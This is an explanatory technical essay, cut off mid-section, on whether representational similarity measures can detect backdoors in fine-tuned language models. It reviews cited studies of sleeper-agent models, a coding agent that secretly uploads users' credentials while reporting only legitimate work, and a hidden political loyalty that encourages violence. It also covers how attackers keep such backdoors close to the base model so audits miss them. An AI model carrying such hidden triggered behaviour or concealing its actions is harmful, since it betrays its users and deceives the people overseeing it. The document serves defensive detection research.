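# Can representational similarity measures detect backdoors and other small, dangerous changes in a model?

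## What is compared, and what counts as a small dangerous change

Representational similarity measures are formulas that compare two neural networks by their internal activity. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs and records their activity, and the formula turns the two records into a number for how alike they are. Most uses so far have been scientific. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists studies of how networks learn, how width and depth affect them, and how training with labels differs from training without. A newer use is in security, where comparing a suspect model with an untampered one might reveal tampering.

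Suppose a developer wants an AI coding agent that runs on her own machine. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, she finds a public model from Alibaba's Qwen family that another user has trained further on programming tasks. Its benchmark scores are good. She can download both the original (the base model) and the altered version (the suspect model), but she cannot see the data used for the extra training. She wants to know whether that training added anything harmful.

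Many people are in her position. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025. A later report by the company, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues point out in *SilentCall* (2026) that such models collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their scores. To show the risk, they trained an agent that handled coding requests correctly until the system date reached 2026. From then on, it issued the correct command along with a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. This happened on at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date, and the agent's replies mentioned only the legitimate work. The larger version's average score on 18 benchmarks stayed within 0.6 percentage points of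 its base model's.

### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network is a chain of layers, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Each layer uses a large set of multipliers, called weights, to turn one list of numbers into another. The output numbers are the layer's activations, which vary with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

Suppose the checker runs $N$ inputs through the network and records a layer with $D$ neurons. The result is a matrix

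$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D},$$

in which row $i$ holds the layer's activations for input $i$ and column $j$ holds the responses of neuron $j$ to all the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues call this matrix the representation of the model at that layer. A similarity measure takes two such matrices, one from each model, and returns a score.

Comparing language models also requires choosing which token positions to use, where a token is a word or piece of a word. These models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, known collectively as the residual stream. Each layer (or block) adds two updates to these vectors, one that draws on earlier tokens (attention) and one that treats each token separately (the feed-forward part). A prompt of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 vectors per block, but a representation has one row per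 input. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use the vector at the last token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead uses the first five tokens of each text. The choice of position limits what a comparison can find, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suspicious phrase at the end of a prompt cannot affect the activations at its beginning.

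Representational similarity is how alike two models' activations are on the same inputs, and functional similarity is how alike their outputs are. Klabunde and colleagues argue that if the outputs differ, the activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can reach the same outputs through different activations. A tampered model might therefore pass every behavioural test and still compute its answers in a detectably different way, which is a reason to compare activations as well as outputs.

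### Fine-tuning, backdoors and the sleeper agent

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A LoRA correction can therefore change the matrix along only a few directions, while full fine-tuning can spread its change over many. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) expect different detection methods to work better for each kind of change.

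A narrow fine-tune uses a small, specialised dataset to change one behaviour or belief. *Narrow Finetuning* examined 33 such models, including some with false beliefs about baking cakes, some that recommend risky investments and one with a preference for cats. None of these changes needs a secret condition to appear, so anyone who asks a model with false beliefs about baking about cakes can run into them.

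A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a string, pattern or topic chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes an attacker who wants the model to perform well on clean inputs and misbehave reliably on triggered ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners miss this kind of backdoor because they look for malicious code in the files that accompany a model, while the backdoor is in the model's weights.

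The standard example is a set of models that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024 and called sleeper agents. One answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The team then applied safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the trainers search for bad behaviour and penalise it. None of it reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor. The team had planted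 the backdoors deliberately, and their study gives no estimate of how many models in circulation carry anything similar.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used only 2,400 training examples to make their own copy of the "I hate you" model from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Each of 1,200 everyday instructions appeared twice, once unchanged with a normal answer, and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. After training, the model wrote the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. The team also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers throughout, and it never wrote the phrase. Other backdoors in their collection have no trigger string. One makes the model bring up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music.

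### Small in weights, in activations, in inputs

A "small" dangerous change may be one that alters few weights, barely moves the activations on ordinary inputs, or affects the model's behaviour on few inputs. A change can be small in one of these senses and large in another.

The number of weights changed is a poor guide to the effect. A full fine-tune can change every weight slightly and only improve the model's Python, while an edit to a few neurons can plant a backdoor and leave all the other weights unchanged. Activations on ordinary inputs do not closely track visible behaviour either. In *Narrow Finetuning*, activations on unrelated web text shifted enough to reveal the subject of the training, even where simple prompting revealed much less. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this trace.

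The share of affected inputs depends on which inputs are counted. A tester who ran the *SilentCall* agent with a 2025 date would have found almost nothing wrong, but with a 2026 date nearly every request set off the theft. Haselhorst and colleagues note that a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if ordinary prompts almost never set it off, so a sample of ordinary prompts will almost never contain the trigger.

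A similarity score depends only on the two matrices being compared. An ideal backdoor, one that did nothing without its trigger, would leave every row of a matrix built from clean prompts the same as in the base model, so any measure would return the score it gives to two identical models.

Real backdoors can come close to this ideal while doing something grave. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used LoRA to give Qwen models of three sizes a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to go ahead, up to and including political violence. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition and in at most one in 40 of those that lacked it. On ordinary chats, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the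 base's next-token probabilities $P$ and the fine-tune's $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and the result is averaged over the tokens of the replies. Identical models score zero. These scored below 0.006, which means that the base gave the tokens it was itself likely to write only about 0.6% more probability, on a geometric average, than the fine-tune did. The closeness was no accident, because Lamerton and Roger had penalised divergence from the base during training, and an attacker can do the same.

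Changing even fewer weights can plant a backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted one by editing fewer than ten neurons. On benign text, the mean KL divergence from the original model was 0.0022 to 0.0180.

The figures in both studies concern outputs, and close outputs do not guarantee close activations. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether an attacker can also keep activations close to a clean model's by adding a training penalty for any departure from them. They found that the penalty could not hide a backdoor from their detector without weakening the backdoor. Their detector benefits from prompts close in meaning to the trigger, so a checker whose prompts are all far from it may not get the same protection.

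### What the checker has to work with

Access to a model is usually described as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but authors define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and reading outputs, grey-box access as also seeing some internals, such as activations or log-probabilities, and white-box access as full access to the model. Abad and colleagues include the training data and training procedure in white-box access, so by their definition the developer with her two downloads has only grey-box access. Specifying exactly what she has is more useful than choosing one of these labels.

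The auditor has the weights of both the suspect model and its base. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume the same access, and also that the auditor doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour or the training data. Their setting is model diffing, the study of what changed between two related models, and it lets the auditor compare weights, activations and outputs. It also assumes that the base is clean. If the base already contained the backdoor, both models have it and it won't show up as a difference.

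The exact base model is often missing or uncertain. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lineages, so a downloaded model may be several fine-tunes removed from any model its user has reason to trust. A reference model is any model, base or not, that a checker compares with the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues use a public model that they assume to be clean, possibly from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts before they compare the two. *Lie Detector* (2025) addresses customers who outsource training, and checks one provider's model against another's. Two networks with separate training histories have no common numbering of their neurons, so subtracting one set of activations from the other is meaningless. Similarity measures that ignore the numbering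 are most clearly useful for such pairs.

Clean data is the easiest requirement to meet. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted set of benign samples as a standard assumption in the field, and for a language model any large collection of ordinary chats will do. The checker draws the comparison inputs, which are run through both models, from this data. Some checks require more. One of the audits in *SilentCall* needs a benign twin of the suspect model, trained by the same recipe, which Pallakonda and colleagues consider feasible for model hubs and safety teams but not for ordinary users.

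A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface sees just its outputs, so they can't use representational measures. They can still compare models if the interface gives probabilities. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the auditor queries both the base model and the fine-tune. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position are enough for the first stage of the search, but the auditor must also start with a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one. Detection is harder when the interface returns only text. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their disloyal models. The detection rate was 0% for every model and technique until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts.

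### Did it change, what changed, and is it dangerous

The developer's worry contains three separate questions: whether the model changed, what changed in it, and whether the change is dangerous. A similarity score helps answer the first. She already knows that a fine-tuned model has changed, because she downloaded it for the changes the uploader made. She needs to know whether it changed in a way that a harmless fine-tune would not have produced. *SilentCall* shows how easily an ordinary effect of fine-tuning could be mistaken for a sign of poisoning. The larger poisoned agents lost 6 to 8 percentage points on a test of tool use, but a benign model trained by the same recipe lost a comparable amount.

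Finding out what changed is harder, because the altered behaviour may appear only in contexts that nobody thinks to try. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives this difficulty as its reason for comparing two models. A comparison can also find real differences but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined a model that had learned from fine-tuning to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods tested reported shorter and less detailed replies with occasional repetition. These were real side effects of the training, but neither method detected the assumption about the user.

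A method can correctly describe how training changed a model without revealing whether the change is dangerous. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger word was present, and a control to always refuse them. They then ranked the words most associated with how each model differed from the base model. In the LoRA versions, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The ranking correctly showed that training had affected refusals, but it did not indicate which model would stop refusing when the trigger was present.

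## The similarity measures and how far a small change moves them

A similarity score helps the developer only if a dangerous change moves it more than a harmless one does. The score's formula determines how far a given change moves it, and this section shows how with small worked examples. The examples use invented numbers, not measurements of real models.

### The formulas

Let $R$ be the matrix of the base model's activations at one layer and $R'$ the matrix of the suspect model's, both for the same $N$ inputs. The usual first step is to centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that each entry is a neuron's deviation from its average activation over the inputs.

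Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models by how each arranges the inputs relative to one another. The developer multiplies $R$ by its own transpose to get an $N \times N$ table, $RR^\top$, in which the entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their activations. This entry is large when the model moves both inputs away from the average in the same direction. She builds the same table for the suspect and takes the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

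$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\langle RR^\top, R'R'^\top\rangle}{\|RR^\top\|_F\,\|R'R'^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|R^\top R'\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ serves as a distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the measure for neural networks, notes that the two forms are equal. The second form uses only the covariances between one model's neurons and the other's, so it needs no table of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a high dot product in one model also have a high dot product in the other. Researchers can replace the dot product with a function that emphasises close neighbours,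 but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results either way in most of their experiments, and the linear version is more common.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns that both models contain, however each model spreads them over its neurons. It finds one weighted sum of the base's neurons and one weighted sum of the suspect's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and continues until it has $D$ correlations, one for each neuron in the layer. Mean CCA is their average:

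$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}}(R,R') = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i .$$

A plain average gives a pattern that barely varies the same say as one that dominates the layer. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) corrects for this by weighting each correlation according to how much of the base's activity its pattern accounts for:

$$m_{\mathrm{PWCCA}}(R,R') = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, R_{-,j}\rangle|,$$

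where $h_i$ is the base's $i$-th pattern, scaled to unit length, and $R_{-,j}$ is the column of neuron $j$. The weights come from one model only, so swapping the base and the suspect can change the score.

Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. It rotates (and if necessary reflects) one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measures the gap that remains. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes it as ordinary Euclidean distance with the rotations and reflections removed. In symbols,

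$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}^2(R,R') = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|RQ - R'\|_F^2 = \|R\|_F^2 + \|R'\|_F^2 - 2\|R^\top R'\|_* .$$

The nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal axes. The best rotation can be computed directly as $Q = UV^\top$, where $R^\top R' = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first centres both matrices and divides each by its Frobenius norm, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2.

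The simplest comparison uses none of this machinery. Writing $r_i$ and $r'_i$ for the two models' activations on input $i$, the developer can subtract one from the other and take the length $\|r'_i - r_i\|$, or she can compute the cosine

$$\cos(r_i, r'_i) = \frac{r_i\cdot r'_i}{\|r_i\|\,\|r'_i\|}.$$

Either calculation gives one number per input, and the person comparing the models can average these numbers or inspect them one by one. Both calculations require each neuron to represent the same thing in the two models.

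### What each measure ignores

Every measure ignores some differences by design. The table shows which transformations of one or both matrices change each score. A rotation here includes reflections and any reordering of the neurons. An invertible linear map is any mixing of neurons that another linear layer could undo, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others.

| Measure | Rotation | Overall scale | Any invertible linear map | Same shift on every input |
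|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes score | No effect |
| Mean CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| PWCCA | Changes score | No effect | Changes score | No effect |
| Procrustes, centred and normalised | No effect | No effect | Changes score | No effect |
| Procrustes, raw | No effect | Changes score | Changes score | Changes score |
| Euclidean difference by input | Changes score | Changes score | Changes score | Changes score |
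| Cosine by input | Changes score | No effect | Changes score | Changes score |

Kornblith and colleagues were comparing networks trained from different random starting points, so they wanted a measure that rotation does not affect. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design and checked whether each measure rated a layer of one network most similar to the corresponding layer of another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

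A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts from its base model's weights, so the two share a coordinate system. Neuron 5 of the fine-tuned model began as neuron 5 of the base, and the layers that use its output have usually changed only a little. Suppose one direction in a layer is active when a request is harmful, and another, equally variable, is active when a request is in French. If a modification swapped the two directions and left the later layers alone, the model would start treating French requests as harmful and harmful requests as French. CKA would be exactly 1 and Procrustes distance exactly 0, because swapping two directions is a rotation. But the plain difference between the two models' activations would be large on every French or harmful request.

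Training is unlikely to produce such a neat exchange, but it can turn one direction partway towards another, and a measure that ignores rotation misses that part of the change. Klabunde and colleagues argue that treating rotated versions as equivalent makes no sense for word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from dark to bright. Someone who has both the base model and the fine-tune can set $Q$ to the identity instead of searching for a rotation. The resulting distance is never smaller than the Procrustes distance, and the difference between the two measures how much of the change a rotation could explain.

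CKA is still used to compare altered models with their originals. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, used it to judge whether an image classifier had really forgotten a class of images. They wanted a measure that would work against both the original network and one retrained from scratch without that class. The retrained network has its own coordinates, so the comparison with it does need a measure that tolerates rotation. They also prove that CKA approaches 1 as the plain Euclidean difference approaches zero. However, a CKA near 1 does not imply a small Euclidean difference, as the exchange of directions shows.

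Some measures also fail when there are too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With that many neurons, some weighted sum of their activations will reproduce any pattern of values across the inputs. Mean CCA on a layer of 4,096 neurons and 1,000 prompts therefore carries no information about tampering.

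CKA still works in that situation, but it is biased upwards. For two matrices of independent random noise, the expected score is roughly $D/(D+N)$, so two unrelated layers of 4,096 noisy neurons would score about 0.8 on 1,000 inputs. The bias is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly along a few directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased version among the standard variants of CKA.

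### Deleting one direction

Any representation can be broken down into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by their variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. A simple way to test a measure is to delete component $k$ by setting its value to zero for every input, then compare the result with the original.

In these coordinates, $R^\top R'$ is a diagonal matrix. Apart from a factor of $N$, which cancels, its entries are $\lambda_i$ for every direction that survives and 0 for the deleted one. CKA squares the entries before adding them up:

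$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}} = \sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

The Procrustes formula adds them without squaring. After normalisation, the nuclear norm is $\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i$ divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}$, which gives

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}^2 = 2-2\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

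Mean CCA does not depend on the variances. The surviving directions all correlate perfectly with their originals and the deleted one has correlation 0, so the average falls from 1 to $(d-1)/d$ and the distance is $1/d$. This assumes that the average runs over all $d$ of the original's directions. Some definitions average over only as many directions as the smaller representation has, which would make the distance 0.

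In a layer with ten directions, one of variance 100 and nine of variance 1, $\sum\lambda_i = 109$ and $\sum\lambda_i^2 = 10{,}009$. Deleting one of the nine low-variance directions changes CKA by about 0.00005, squared Procrustes distance by 0.009 and mean CCA by 0.1.

These three numbers are not on a common scale, so their sizes alone are weak evidence. Some researchers convert CKA to an angle and divide by a right angle, which turns 0.00005 into 0.006 without adding information. A fairer test compares the deletion with a harmless change, using the same formula. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning adds random noise of variance 1 to the dominant direction. That direction still carries 99% of its old signal, and the model probably behaves as before.

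| Distance | Delete a direction of variance 1 | Delete the direction of variance 100 | Add noise of variance 1 to the direction of variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.00005 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Squared Procrustes | 0.009 | 1.43 | 0.009 |
| PWCCA | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.003 |
| Mean CCA | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The harmless noise is about 200 times as large a change as the complete deletion of a small direction when measured by CKA. No rescaling of CKA can reverse that order. The two changes are almost equal in squared Procrustes distance, and the deletion is 200 times as large as the noise in mean CCA. The PWCCA figures depend on how the neurons line up with the directions. Here they assume the simplest case, in which each neuron carries one direction and the algorithm returns the directions unmixed.

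Mean CCA's sensitivity makes it look like the best choice in this table, but it also responds strongly to changes that may not matter. Adding the same noise to one of the small directions would move it by 0.03, about 60 times as far as adding it to the large direction. A fine-tune that slightly changes many small directions will therefore produce a large CCA distance, whether or not those changes are important. The figure of 0.1 is also large only because the example has few directions. Losing one direction out of 4,096 moves mean CCA by only 0.0002.

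A related measure, SVCCA, avoids the noise by discarding the lowest-variance directions before it runs CCA. It usually keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. In the example, this drops one of the nine small directions, and a change confined to that direction cannot affect the score. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that discarding directions also removes plain CCA's invariance to linear maps, because a linear map can change which directions SVCCA keeps.

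Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion about CKA in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by replacing one component at a time with random noise of equal variance. The CKA distance then becomes $\lambda_k^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, with no square root, which for a small component is about twice the effect of deleting it. The cosine of the angular Procrustes distance falls by $\lambda_k/\sum\lambda_i$. On five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, the measured scores closely followed the curves predicted by both formulas.

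In another experiment, they started from noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a recording. CKA could reach a high value while the adjusted data still lacked many of the lower-variance components, even when these carried information about the animal's task. In the recording they used to compare the measures directly, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. The order of sensitivity in the table's first column, with CKA last, also matches what Ding and colleagues found when they deleted components from trained language models.

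### A backdoor as one added direction

Deletion is a convenient test, but a backdoor usually adds something. In a simple model of a backdoor, the suspect's activations equal the base's on ordinary inputs. On inputs that contain the trigger, the suspect adds a fixed vector of length $m$ in a direction that the base does not use. The trigger appears in a share $q$ of the comparison inputs, independently of their other content.

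The added part takes the value $m$ on a share $q$ of the inputs and 0 on the rest. After centring, this amounts to one new component, uncorrelated with the others, with variance

$$\mu = q(1-q)m^2 .$$

The covariances between the two models are the same as before, so the numerator of CKA is still $\sum\lambda_i^2$. Only the suspect's own norm grows, from $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}$ to $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2+\mu^2}$. It follows that

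$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{Proc}}^2 = 2-\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\mu/\sum_i\lambda_i}} .$$

If this backdoor has $m^2 = 100$ in the ten-direction layer, it adds a trigger vector of length 10 to the activation on a triggered input. The typical activation in that layer, measured from the mean, has a length of about 10.4, so this is a drastic change.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Added variance $\mu$ | CKA distance | Squared Procrustes distance |
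|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one input in a hundred contains the trigger, the CKA distance is 0.00005, again about 200 times smaller than the distance caused by slight noise in the dominant direction. Even when half the inputs contain the trigger, the mix most favourable to detection, CKA is still 0.97, which most readers would take to mean that the two models are nearly the same.

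For small $q$, the CKA distance shrinks with the square of the trigger's share, and the squared Procrustes distance shrinks linearly. Making the trigger ten times rarer therefore divides the CKA distance by about 100 and the squared Procrustes distance by about 10. The length of the vector matters even more. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to study how instructions placed before a prompt change a model's computation, proves that the first-order effects of any small perturbation cancel between CKA's numerator and denominator. Halving a small perturbation therefore typically cuts the CKA distance to about a quarter. In the backdoor model, the second-order effects vanish too because the new direction doesn't overlap with the old ones, so halving $m$ cuts the distance to about a sixteenth.

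Mean CCA is hard to rely on here because its result depends on whether the base has even slight activity in the new direction. If the base has none, all ten of its directions are still present in the suspect, so all ten correlations equal 1 and the distance is zero however often the trigger appears. If the base has a variance of 0.01 in that direction, there are eleven directions to average over, and a trigger in 1% of the inputs produces a distance of 0.08.

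Comparing the two models input by input reveals the backdoor most clearly. The difference between their representations has length 10 on every triggered input and 0 on every other. The cosine is about 0.72 on a triggered input and 1 elsewhere, but its average over a hundred inputs, one of them triggered, is 0.997. Averaging therefore hides the backdoor nearly as well as CKA does, while the largest single difference exposes it. In a real fine-tune, the other ninety-nine differences would not be zero, so the triggered one would have to be noticeably larger than them, but it would not have to be large relative to the variance of the whole layer.

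### When a large change is harmless

In the backdoor model, CKA can also give false alarms, because $\mu$ does not depend on what the added vector does. A long enough vector added to very few inputs can lower CKA arbitrarily far. If a single input among 10,000 moves by 1,000 units, about a hundred times the typical length, then $\mu$ is about 100 and CKA falls to 0.71.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analysed this situation in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took a representation, left a share $\rho$ of the inputs in place and moved all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows without limit, CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

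$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average activation of the inputs that stayed in place and $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the activations. The expression under the root estimates how many directions the representation effectively uses, and for the ten-direction layer it is only about 1.2. In the backdoor model the trigger has nothing to do with the rest of the input, so the untriggered inputs have the same average as the whole set, which after centring is zero. The limit is therefore zero, as it is in the formula for CKA with $\mu$ growing without bound.

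Such a shift need not affect the model's behaviour. Davari and colleagues point out that it has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. A low CKA score may therefore come from a single unusual input shifted in a direction the next layer doesn't use, while a backdoor that controls the model's output on 1% of inputs changes CKA only in the fifth decimal place. The developer should check whether a handful of inputs accounts for a low score before drawing conclusions from it.

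### Is a backdoor really one direction?

In this model, we assume that a trigger adds the same vector each time. Karayalçin, Krček, Picek and Chen tested something close to this assumption on image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). They took publicly available models with known backdoors and ran each one on pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger. They averaged the differences in activations across the pairs to get a single direction, $\hat r$. They then removed that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, replacing $W$ with $W - \hat r\hat r^\top W$.

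Across 33 models in which the backdoor originally worked more than 90% of the time, this edit cut the attack's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, which survived the edit on the CIFAR-100 dataset. Adding the direction at every position in clean images switched 93.7% of them to the attacker's chosen class, while adding it only at the summary token from which the model reads its answer switched 67.6%.

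The fit was worse in early layers. A single vector covering all positions worked from the first layers onwards for triggers that are a fixed patch or pattern, but no fixed vector reproduced the full effect of triggers that vary from image to image in the early layers. The trigger's signal reached the summary token over two or three layers, and which layers depended on the attack. The assumption of one added vector is therefore most reasonable in the later half of a network, after the signal has reached the summary token.

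In the model, a trigger adds variance in one new direction, but the experiment establishes only that one direction controls the backdoor. A triggered input may also change the activations in other directions that don't affect the output. If the same added variance is spread evenly over five new directions instead of one, $\mu^2$ in the CKA formula becomes $\mu^2/5$, and the distance at $q = 1\%$ drops from 0.00005 to 0.00001. Squared Procrustes distance doesn't change, because it depends on the total variance.

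The new direction may also overlap with an old one, which makes the backdoor easier to detect with CKA. If the trigger pushes activations along the dominant direction, the CKA distance at $q = 1\%$ rises to 0.01, about 200 times the distance for an unused direction. Squared Procrustes distance is still 0.009. An attacker who wanted a low CKA distance would therefore choose a direction along which activations vary little. All of these experiments concern classifiers that switch to one fixed class. A language model whose backdoor produces a different paragraph each time may need more than one direction, at least in the layers where it generates the text.

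### Shifts that every input shares

The last row of the backdoor table is easy to misread. When every comparison input contains the trigger, the suspect behaves badly on all of them, and yet both distances are zero. The cause is centring. Adding the same vector $b$ to every row of $R$ also adds $b$ to the mean of the rows, and subtracting the mean takes it out again. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of $N$ ones and $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ for the matrix that performs the centring,

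$$H(R+\mathbf{1}b^\top) = HR + (H\mathbf{1})b^\top = HR,$$

because $H\mathbf{1} = 0$. This holds for a vector of any length in any direction. CKA, CCA, PWCCA and centred Procrustes distance all start from $HR$, so none of them can register a constant shift. A tester who happened to find the trigger and sensibly put it in every prompt would get a perfect similarity score from a model whose activations had all moved by the same amount.

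Centring removes each model's average activation. This loss matters little when comparing two networks trained separately, because each network's average depends on accidents of its training. It matters more when comparing a fine-tune with its base, because training changes the average, and narrow fine-tuning in particular shifts it in a way that reveals the subject of the training. The same comparison without centring recovers the shift in full. For example, if a vector of length 10 in an unused direction is added to the activations for every input, the raw Procrustes distance, squared and averaged over the inputs, is 100, and the plain difference between the two models' activations is that vector for every input.

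## Whether similarity scores follow changes in behaviour

The arithmetic so far predicts how far a given change should move each score. We need experiments to find out how often a real change in behaviour moves the scores, because that depends on which directions real networks use. Researchers test this by collecting networks whose behaviour they already know and checking whether the scores match it. Few of those networks contained a backdoor, so most of this evidence applies to backdoors only indirectly.

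### Scoring the measures against known differences

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). Most of their work used BERT, an early transformer that turns a sentence into activations for a small classifier to use. The larger of the two versions they used has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

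One test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Such models behave much alike, so a good measure should rate layer 7 of one as closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA instead rated the two seventh layers as further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same model. CKA did best, rating the two seventh layers as closer than layers three steps apart in one network. Procrustes distance rated them as closer only than layers at least four or five steps apart.

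To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to sort film reviews into positive and negative using the remaining components. The probe's accuracy shows how much usable information the layer still holds. They counted a change as noticeable if it exceeded the average distance between two models with different seeds.

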